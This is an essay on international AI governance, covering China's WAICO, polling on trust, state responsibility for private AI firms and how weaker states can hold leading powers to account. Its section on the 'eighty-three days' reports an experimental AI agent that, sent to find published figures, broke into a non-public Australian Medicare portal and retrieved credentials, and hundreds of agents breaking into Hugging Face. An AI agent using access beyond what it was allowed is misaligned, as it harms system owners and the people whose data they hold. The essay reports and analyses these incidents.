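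The host may have much more influence in practice than its one vote suggests. Magliveras notes that WAICO can accept money from governments, companies and individuals if its council approves, and he describes it as a project that one state has devised and so far carried out. SESEC observes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

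Some leaders expressed something like recognition at WAICO's launch. Kazakhstan's president said he appreciated China's leadership in founding the organisation, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. But he added that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which applies to China as much as to the United States.

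### What people tell pollsters

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed Americans and about 28,000 adults in 24 other countries. It asked how much they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the results, published that October, 53 per cent of people in the median country trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

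Europe has no company at the front of the field, so the result for the EU suggests that people do not assume whoever builds the best AI is also the best at controlling it. This is a problem for anyone who claims a managing role on the basis of a technological lead.

The survey cannot show much about whether people think the United States or China is entitled to decide for other countries. Someone may trust the United States to regulate AI effectively and still think it has no right to decide for Brazil. Pew's question also did not mention catastrophic risks, so some respondents may have been thinking of fake videos. The interviews ended before the 2025 action plans, WAICO and the order on Anthropic's models. Of the countries that later signed the WAICO agreement, Pew surveyed only Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. A median also gives each country the same weight, whatever its size.

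Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks about 2,000 South-East Asian officials, academics, business people and others which side their region should choose if it were forced to align with China or the United States. In 2024, 50.5 per cent chose China, and in 2025, 52.3 per cent chose the United States, so a shift of less than three percentage points reversed the majority. The respondents are an educated elite, and the question forces a choice that most governments in the region are trying to avoid. Answers may reflect trade, fear or geography, and the question does not measure views on who should bear special responsibilities in AI.

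### Recognition or a bargain for technology?

Many governments have signed partly for the benefits. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that at the Shanghai conference Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and new centres for applying AI. If the 37 other founding members took all the places, each would get about 27 a year, which is useful but unlikely to win any government's loyalty. Access to computing power would be worth far more. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit called for affordable access to computing power and AI models, and complained of "unilateral coercive measures". Iran has been under American sanctions for decades, so it has reasons to join that have little to do with China's claim to be responsible.

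China also gains from the arrangement. When asked what its AI industry would get, Xue said Chinese companies could deploy systems and build infrastructure in member countries, and learn from applications developed there. There is nothing wrong with this, and a bargain can benefit both sides. The United States offers a similar bargain through Pax Silica, with supply chains instead of training.

A government's response to a better offer can show whether it recognises a great power's claim to responsibility or has only struck a bargain. If Washington matched China's training places and also offered cheaper computing power, a government that had joined WAICO for the technology would lose interest, while one that recognised China's role would keep consulting Beijing about shared dangers. The same test applies to America's partners if Chinese models become cheaper and equally good.

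Complaints also help show whether others see a power as a trustee with duties to them or as a supplier. When a European Commission spokesman objected in June that American measures must not discriminate against partners, he was appealing at least partly to what the United States owed its friends. The researcher who recommended contracts backed by trade threats was treating the United States as a supplier. If WAICO's members criticised China for releasing a model without adequate tests, and cited its promises to prevent loss of control, that would be better evidence that they saw China as a trustee than praise at a launch. The evidence would be stronger still if China then changed its plans.

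Recognition would also be more convincing from states that need little from the claimant. China seems to know this, because it has invited both of its main critics to join WAICO. Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* reports an offer to the European Commission, though the EU had already joined Pax Silica. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that China's ambassador in Washington made a similar offer to the United States in November. If the EU or the United States accepted, nobody could attribute it to the training places, but it would not prove that either regarded China as the responsible power, since they might join to keep an eye on it.

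## Who is responsible when private firms build frontier AI

The US and Chinese governments both want other countries to see them as responsible AI powers, but companies decide which frontier systems to train and release. English School writers assign special responsibilities to states, so their theory does not directly cover an incident like the one in June 2026, when an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website with no known involvement by anyone in the US government.

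One view is that the company's home state should answer for such an incident. Another is that companies this powerful now have the duties of a great power themselves. A compromise is to divide responsibility between the company and the state. The choice affects whom Australia should complain to, who should pay, and whether a leading AI state can take credit for systems it did not build.

### Eighty-three days

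The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was supposed to use published figures. Instead it got into a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

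Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that officials later gave parliament. All dates are Australian.

- 19 June: the agent enters the portal, and nobody notices.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public.
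- 11 September: staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: the agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's digital intelligence service and takes the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, VOA reports. OpenAI then began checking its earlier training and tests, and it found the incident Albanese announced only because of that check.

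The email telling Australia about the breach arrived 83 days after it happened, when OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. The Australians then took nine days to tell their prime minister.

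Information Age's account of these exchanges mentions no American officials. OpenAI wrote to an Australian agency, Australian intelligence officials contacted OpenAI, and Albanese complained to Altman by phone. Australia also depended on OpenAI for the facts, and OpenAI's account changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (such as passwords or access keys), but in its statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

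### What the Sydney hearing obtained

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and admitted that the company should have warned Australia much sooner. He also accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He disclosed that the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

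The committee also obtained promises from OpenAI to notify victims at once, even with incomplete information, and to check its agents' tests back to November 2025. The company now monitored models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports early evidence that OpenAI was keeping its word, since it had told the state of New South Wales about a further breach within 48 hours.

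The hearing led to no penalty or compensation. Australia's federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Kwon appeared in large part because OpenAI wants customers and influence in Australia. A company might not send anyone to a similar hearing in Kenya if it did little business there.

### When private conduct counts as the state's

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for wrongful acts by its own officials and by bodies that exercise governmental authority. It is responsible for a private company's acts mainly if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own.

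The International Court of Justice had already applied both parts of this rule. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the Court held Iran responsible at first only for failing to protect the embassy, not for the attack itself. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation, the Court treated it as an act of the Iranian state. In 1986 the Court set a high standard for control. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the Court would not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

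By this standard, the Medicare breach was not an act of the United States. OpenAI set the task, and there is no sign that an official directed it. Washington's June order on Anthropic's models shows that it can control an AI company, but that power is not the same as directing a particular act.

A state can still be responsible for failing to prevent harm by private actors or to warn others about it. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. If American officials had known in August that an American AI agent had entered an Australian system and had said nothing, Australia could cite this case against them. No public evidence shows that they knew.

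Australia could also argue that Washington failed to regulate OpenAI with due diligence, but it would struggle to prove it. The no-harm rule concerns significant harm, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese himself called the direct implications minor. The breach also happened before the one at Hugging Face, so Washington could say it had little warning. That excuse would be much weaker if a similar breach happened today.

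Australia is considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a review for the government suggested. A company would commit the offence if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The offence would make OpenAI answerable to Australia, but it would not change the American government's responsibility.

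### A satellite falls on Canada

In space, states accept much more responsibility for private companies. During negotiations in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate there, while the United States was about to let private companies run communications satellites. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which allows private companies to operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" there, including private ones, and requires them to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". Under a 1972 convention, a state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by objects that it launches or that others launch from its territory, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

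Canada tested these rules after Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over the Northwest Territories on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canadian and American teams searched for months and found some fragments radioactive enough to kill. Canada complained that Moscow had not warned it that the satellite was about to come down and had been slow to answer urgent questions about the reactor.

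The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million. In January 1979 Canada claimed about C$6 million, covering only the costs it would not otherwise have had. The convention defines damage as injury to people or harm to property, but the debris had fallen mostly on empty land. Canada argued that dangerous radioactive material had damaged the land by making it unfit for use. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

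Canada therefore recovered about a fifth of its costs, more than three years after the crash, under rules that strongly favour the victim. Cosmos 954 belonged to a government, so the case did not test the rule on private companies. But if a Soviet company had owned the satellite, Canada would have had the same claim against the Soviet government and would not have had to negotiate with the company.

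| | Space objects | Ordinary state responsibility | White House accord on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the home state answer for a company? | Yes | Only if it directed or adopted the conduct, or failed in its own duties | No |
| Must the state supervise? | Yes, continuously | It must take reasonable steps against significant harm abroad | No, companies supervise themselves |
| What must a foreign victim show? | Damage on the ground and whose object caused it | A breach of duty by the state | The accord gives victims no claim |

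The American government would have to pay foreign claims for damage from private space launches, so it has a reason to make sure launch companies are careful. American law requires these companies to get a licence and carry insurance, and the government may cover further claims up to a limit. If the government were also liable for harm that American AI companies caused abroad, it would have a financial reason to inspect their laboratories.

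The comparison with space launches has limits. Other countries can see a rocket launch, and Canadians could pick up pieces of the satellite, but Australia did not know it had a claim. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for a government to authorise individually, so it would have to license the company or the training programme. Strict liability could also encourage a company to hide incidents that would cost it money. Australia's plan partly addresses this, since companies that report in time are expected to get some protection from penalties.

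### Companies as great powers

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) go furthest in treating companies as political actors in their own right. They argue that governments neither understand nor control AI, so technology companies should attend international summits and sign agreements on it. They compare the companies to the largest banks, which regulators watch closely because the failure of one could endanger the whole financial system. They also argue that developers and owners, rather than governments, should have to prove that their systems are safe.

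Bremmer and Suleyman do not think power entitles companies to the same rights as states, which act on behalf of their citizens, and they would leave governments with a final veto. Companies would therefore take on a great power's burdens without the privileges in premise 3 of the five-step argument. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when he co-wrote the essay, so he had an interest in giving companies a say in governance, but he was also arguing for rules that would bind his own company.

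Albanese's call to Altman fits their account fairly well, but companies are poor substitutes for states as the final bearers of responsibility. They can go bankrupt, and Australia cannot sue one at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes only between states. The British East India Company is a discouraging precedent. It won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and kept collecting them during the famine of 1769–70, which may have killed millions. Parliament began to supervise the company more closely in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its government of India until 1858.

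The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer a model for dividing responsibility between states and companies. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies must respect human rights whether or not the state does its part. The principles are not legally binding, but under them, neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

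For AI, the tasks divide fairly naturally between the company and its home state. The company usually knows about an incident first, so it should warn the victim and repair the damage. The state should make sure it does, inform other governments, and pay if the company cannot. This division is more convincing than either of the simpler views because OpenAI had information that the US government may have lacked, and only the government can force every American laboratory to report.

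### What Washington and the companies ask of each other

American officials had some oversight of AI companies before the breach became public. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But testing models before they reach the market might not catch a problem like the one in Australia, which involved a model OpenAI never planned to sell.

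On 29 September, five days after Albanese's announcement, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The companies also promise to ensure that their models do not "access technical systems in unintended ways", the kind of failure that affected Australia.

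These measures are sensible, but the accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four commitments requires a company to warn a foreign government after an incident. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that AI agents had also got into American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, so the United States had its own reasons to want better controls.

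The accord begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This makes it harder to argue that American leadership in AI is a service to international order. Bessent presents the companies' technological lead as national protection for which the United States deserves credit. If the United States takes credit for the benefits of private AI, it should also accept blame for the damage. If its government treats the damage as the companies' own affair, it gives up much of its claim to be managing the technology.

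The companies have asked for more than the accord provides. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting because it would make clear what governments expect. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

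The other two steps need governments, because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and only states can make a treaty. Amodei's appeal therefore strengthens the case that Washington should act, but it doesn't relieve Anthropic of responsibility for what it builds in the meantime. A company that considers the pace dangerous can still delay its own most dangerous work, though it may fall behind less careful rivals.

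### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

Bremmer and Suleyman think China may have more control than Western governments because it has integrated technology companies "into the fabric of the state". The Chinese government has bought small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of some large internet companies, and the Communist Party has branches inside many private firms. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin.

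This influence does not make every Chinese AI accident an act of the Chinese state. International lawyers do not attribute a company's conduct to a government merely because the government owns shares in it, and Chinese companies compete with one another and make many of their own decisions. But a government that can stop a share sale at two days' notice would struggle to claim that it could do nothing about a reckless training programme, so its greater control raises the standard of due diligence it must meet.

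China also requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in some cases within hours. Foreign victims may not benefit, because the reports go to Chinese officials. In the Medicare case, the company eventually told the victim, and the US government may have known nothing. If a Chinese AI agent caused a similar breach, the Chinese government might find out first, and the victim would have to wait for the government to tell them.

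### Signs that a home state has taken responsibility

A change in who bears the burden would be better evidence of responsibility than a statement of regret, though the statement would be welcome. The US-China incident channel needs a reporting law, which would be a large step if it also covered models that companies use only internally and if the home state passed the warnings on to affected governments. After the next breach like the one in Australia, the US government should inform the Australian government within days, even if the company would rather wait.

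A commitment to pay for harm abroad would be more convincing still. The home state could require companies to insure against such harm, accept claims from foreign governments without requiring proof of negligence, and pay whatever the insurance did not cover. If the United States paid a claim without admitting liability, as the Soviet Union did after its satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada, other countries could still cite the payment as a precedent.

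The strongest sign that the US government treats foreigners' safety as its own responsibility would be a penalty for harm that fell entirely on foreigners. When it restricted Anthropic's models in June, it was protecting its own national security. No public report up to early December suggests that it has penalised OpenAI for the breach in Australia, a case in which the United States would gain little by acting. It would be taking responsibility for foreigners' safety if it stopped a profitable American project because the project endangered people in Brazil or Kenya.

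## How weaker states can hold the leading AI powers to account

Australia's parliament got an apology and several promises from OpenAI, which wanted Australian customers. Getting an answer from the US or Chinese government is harder, and a country such as Kenya or Nepal has much less to bargain with than Australia.

### A standard, information and a sanction

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Accountability therefore requires a standard, information about conduct, and a sanction. A city can hold a restaurant to account because it has a hygiene code, sends an inspector, and can close the kitchen. If the city could not close the kitchen, the owner could ignore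 the inspector's report.

Accountability also requires both sides to broadly accept the standard and the judge's authority. So a state that bombs another to punish it, or merely bargains hard over tariffs, is not holding it to account. Such pressure may restrain a powerful state very effectively, but it can serve a bad cause just as well.

Accountability also comes after the act, although fear of a sanction can deter people beforehand. A sanction would be useless after a global catastrophe, so other states would need to hold a government to account for earlier conduct, such as letting a laboratory skip a safety test.

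Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of who may judge a power-holder. The delegation model gives that right to those who entrusted the power-holder with its role, while the participation model gives it to those affected by its decisions. Other states have not given the United States or China a special role in AI, so their claim to judge the two rests on participation. For example, a Kenyan endangered by an American AI project can object to it even though she never gave the United States any authority.

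### Which mechanisms need consent?

Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms that operate in world politics:

- Hierarchical: a superior can dismiss or demote a subordinate.
- Supervisory: one organisation oversees another, as states oversee the World Bank.
- Fiscal: a funder can withhold money.
- Legal: a court decides whether someone has broken the law.
- Market: investors and customers can take their money elsewhere.
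- Peer: counterparts can refuse to cooperate.
- Public reputational: a wider public thinks less of the offender.

The United States and China answer to no higher authority, and neither depends on grants from abroad. Foreign supervision would require their consent, as would a binding court judgment in most cases. Market, peer and reputational mechanisms do not require it. Grant and Keohane conclude that great powers consistently face only peer and reputational accountability, and that even these can fail. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia denied that an American attack on Iraq would be legitimate, and the United States attacked anyway.

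Their main exception was the World Trade Organization, where powerful states had accepted binding rulings. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. Because the body has no judges, a government that loses a trade dispute can now leave the ruling unresolved by appealing it. A strong state can therefore withdraw its consent in practice without formally leaving.

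### Forty scientists and a meeting in Geneva

In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms, which began in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the panel must publish an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts that draws together existing research. It has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand unpublished test results.

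Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, AP (2026) reports. Two of the members chosen are American and two are Chinese. The United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments and lost 117 to 2, with its allies in Europe and Asia voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. The American delegate said her country would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel went ahead without US approval, but it will still need American cooperation to learn much of what AI companies have not published.

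The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the meeting had more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and describes the Dialogue as the first forum of its kind open to every government. A week earlier, the panel had published a preliminary report warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

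The meeting called for inclusive AI governance (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026) but produced no binding commitments, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to change anything. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the participants' statements about a forum that could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace. The participants came closest to agreement on access to the technology.

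Governments showed the same preference in the written submissions. They were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire. A government that mainly wants training and computing power may be reluctant to criticise the countries that can supply them. This is a problem for every mechanism here, since weaker states may prefer to use any leverage they have to gain access to these resources.

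China supports both bodies, and its ambassador, Fu, has said they should deliver "practical outcomes". Beijing gives up little by supporting them as long as neither can demand anything of Chinese laboratories. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI. The UN has postponed its discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

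The broad majority behind the panel did not last when Russia became the sponsor. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (42 in Russian outlets), according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that the draft opposes a monopoly of AI by a handful of companies and states. Brazil, India and China voted for it, while the United States and the European Union objected. Fewer than half of the states taking part voted in favour. Evidently, many governments that want the UN to assess AI don't want Russia to lead the effort.

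Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The panel can still help with peer and reputational pressure if it publishes facts that governments would rather keep quiet. For example, it could list each year which governments and companies had answered its questions about serious incidents and which had refused.

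### Asking a court, and suing in one

In an *advisory opinion*, the International Court of Justice answers a legal question from the General Assembly or another authorised UN body. No state is a defendant, so the United States and China could not stop a majority from asking about AI, but the answer would not bind them. In a *contentious case*, one state sues another and the judgment is binding, but the Court can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. States can accept it through a general declaration, a treaty clause, or an agreement to submit a single dispute.

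The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, while Nicaragua was suing it there, and the People's Republic of China has never given a general acceptance. No AI treaty gives the Court jurisdiction over either country. A state that won a case against either would have to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and the loser could veto the request.

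On 24 April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed cases against nine states at the International Court of Justice over nuclear disarmament (Fietta, *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*). It asked the Court to declare that the states had breached their duty to negotiate disarmament and to order them to comply within a year (ILA Reporter, *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice*, 2017). Of the nine, only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six, including the United States and China, never began.

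Britain replied that it had no dispute with the Marshall Islands, and the International Court of Justice agreed. Its *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) explains that a dispute must exist before the suit begins, and that the defendant must have known, or could not have failed to know, that the other state opposed its view. In 2013 the Marshall Islands had urged all nuclear states to do more, which the court took as encouragement rather than an accusation. In February 2014 it had said that nuclear states were failing in their legal obligations, but Britain did not attend the conference where it said this, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong. Votes on UN resolutions did not establish a dispute either, because a resolution may contain many propositions and a vote for the whole does not show a state's view of each.

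In the case against Britain, the judges split eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, cast the deciding vote. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports a nine-to-seven result in the cases against India and Pakistan. All six judges from nuclear-armed countries voted for Britain's objection. Judges do not represent their governments, and Abraham said he was following recent rulings that he had once doubted. But Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez, a law lecturer at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, wrote that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States".

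A country that wants to sue over AI should first send the other government a letter that names the project, the danger and the rule it has broken, so that nobody can deny there is a dispute. That is easy to do, but the letter doesn't create jurisdiction, and a state that could be sued can withdraw its consent. In February 2017, for example, Britain changed its declaration to exclude nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had also consented.

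Judge Tomka thought that there was a dispute, but that the Court could not judge Britain's record on negotiations without examining the other nuclear powers, which were not before it. A court asked to enforce a duty to stop an AI race would face the same problem if only one of the racers were before it.

An advisory opinion avoids these obstacles. The Court could be asked whether states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as Druzin and colleagues argue they do. If the judges agreed, other governments could cite that duty in negotiations and in national courts. Advisory opinions have sometimes influenced strong states. In 2019 the Court advised Britain to end its administration of the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claims, and in 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand them over, though the treaty then met American objections. But six years is a long time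 in AI, and giving up a lead in the technology would be far harder for the United States than giving up the islands would be for Britain.

### Europe's power over its own market

The EU AI Act lets the European Union penalise AI companies without American or Chinese consent. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that sell the most capable models in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

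Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion and earns a fifth of it in Europe. The largest possible fine would be €1.5 billion, so if delaying a model for tests would cost €2 billion, the company might prefer to pay the fine. An order to withdraw the model would be a greater threat, because it would put up to €10 billion of annual revenue at risk.

European regulators have used market access as leverage before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The order concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk, but it changed what the company did. Regulators appear to have issued no fines in the first four months of their new powers over general-purpose models.

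Using these powers to withdraw a model would deprive European hospitals and businesses of it, and Washington might retaliate. After the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion under EU competition rules in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Act also exempts military systems and mostly doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have applied to the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

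Smaller markets have little of this power alone. A country that supplied half of one per cent of a company's revenue could ban its models with little effect on the company, but thirty such countries would control 15 per cent. They would also have to keep the ban in force when the company offered one of them a discount. Market access can make the *company* accountable by Grant and Keohane's definition, because a public rule and a legal process apply to it. The company's home state comes under only indirect pressure.

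### Machines, minerals and places to build

Countries that supply the physical inputs to AI can put pressure on the leading states more directly. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted exports of other chip-making equipment. Both acted under American pressure, so the measures helped one leading state hold back the other.

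The Dutch would find it much harder to use the same power against the United States. ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made in San Diego, and China accounted for over a third of the company's sales in 2024, so ASML could not easily afford to lose its American customers as well. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Either country would hurt itself badly by cutting off supplies, and neither has used that power to demand safer AI from Washington.

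Minerals give some poorer countries a little leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, which goes mainly into batteries. It suspended exports in February 2025, and by the end of the year the price had more than doubled. Congo wanted more money for its cobalt and made no demand about technology. China made the most effective recent use of minerals. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and within weeks Washington suspended some of its own export restrictions in a wider bargain. Material pressure can therefore change American policy, but in this case it came from the other leading state. In Grant and Keohane's terms it was bargaining, because it did not rest on a shared standard.

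A country that hosts data centres controls the land, electricity and permits they need. Singapore stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much power. A host could also require incident reports or outside inspection, though it would risk losing investment to its neighbours. Such requirements would affect China more than the United States, because Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing power abroad, while American companies keep most of their largest sites at home.

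Weaker states may also lose leverage by waiting. If AI erodes the advantage many poorer countries have in cheap labour, as Abungu and colleagues expect, those countries will depend more on rich ones and have less to bargain with.

### Six governments and a test moratorium

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania, none of which had a nuclear arsenal, appealed to the five nuclear powers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The group, which became known as the Six Nation Initiative, met in New Delhi in January 1985, repeated the appeal and called for a test ban. It later offered to help monitor a halt in tests, which answered the American objection that the Soviet Union might cheat.

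The Soviet Union began a moratorium on nuclear testing in August 1985 and planned to end it on 31 March 1986. On 28 February the six asked both superpowers not to test before their next summit. Gorbachev replied in March that the Soviet Union would not resume testing after the deadline until the United States tested again. The United States did so within days. Moscow later extended its moratorium for its own reasons, then resumed testing in February 1987.

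The six can therefore claim a small part in prolonging Soviet restraint, but not in starting it, since Gorbachev had strong reasons to save money and embarrass Washington. The same appeal had no visible effect on the United States, which went on testing until 1992. Their offer of monitors may have mattered more in the long run, because it helped make foreign inspection a normal subject of negotiation. In July 1986 Soviet officials let private American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site.

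Middle powers have not yet made a comparable appeal on AI that includes an offer of verification. In November 2024 the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, formed a network of AI safety institutes. The network compares testing methods and includes the United States, so it is better placed to agree on measurements than to criticise Washington. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Baerbock wants coalitions to act without waiting for all 193 UN members to agree.

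A modern version of the six could offer the neutral inspectors that both leading states need. Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and others might train a joint team and propose that it inspect American and Chinese laboratories on equal terms. Either government could refuse, but it would then have to explain why even neutral inspectors were unacceptable.

### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Who holds it | Does it need a leading state's consent? | Main cost of using it | Use so far |
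|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members | Not to meet or report, but to see secret results | Diplomatic friction | One preliminary report and one meeting |
| Advisory opinion | A majority in the General Assembly | No | Years of delay | On nuclear weapons and climate, not AI |
| Contentious case | A state with a legal claim | Yes | Legal fees and possible retaliation | Marshall Islands lost on jurisdiction |
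| EU market access | The EU | No | Lost products and trade threats | In force, with no known fine for these models |
| Chips and equipment | Mainly Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | No, though Taiwan needs American defence and the Netherlands needs American parts | Lost sales and security | Against China, at American urging |
| Minerals, energy and sites | Producers and host countries | No | Lost income and investment | For prices and power supply, not AI safety |
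| Collective protest | Any group of states | No | Little, unless a target retaliates | Small effect on Soviet testing |

The mechanisms that need no consent tend to lack either a shared standard or a strong sanction, but weaker states could combine them. An advisory opinion could state the duty, the UN panel could report who was neglecting it, and the EU and several host countries could make access to their markets and sites depend on compliance. None of these steps needs a Security Council vote. This would still depend on governments with different interests, and the General Assembly's November vote suggests they might easily disagree.

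### What would count as success?

If the European Commission found a dangerous flaw in an American AI model, the company could fix it only for European users or for everyone. A worldwide fix would make Kenyans safer, but the US government would not have changed its own conduct. If Congress then required every American AI laboratory to run the Commission's test, and officials or legislators cited the European finding, foreign pressure would have influenced the government itself.

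Timing is helpful but weak evidence that foreign pressure changed a government's policy, as Gorbachev's moratorium shows. The evidence is stronger when the government makes a sacrifice it had publicly refused to make, and when it treats similar projects differently if nobody abroad complains about them. Internal papers would be better still, because they can show what officials intended before the pressure began, but governments usually keep them classified for decades.

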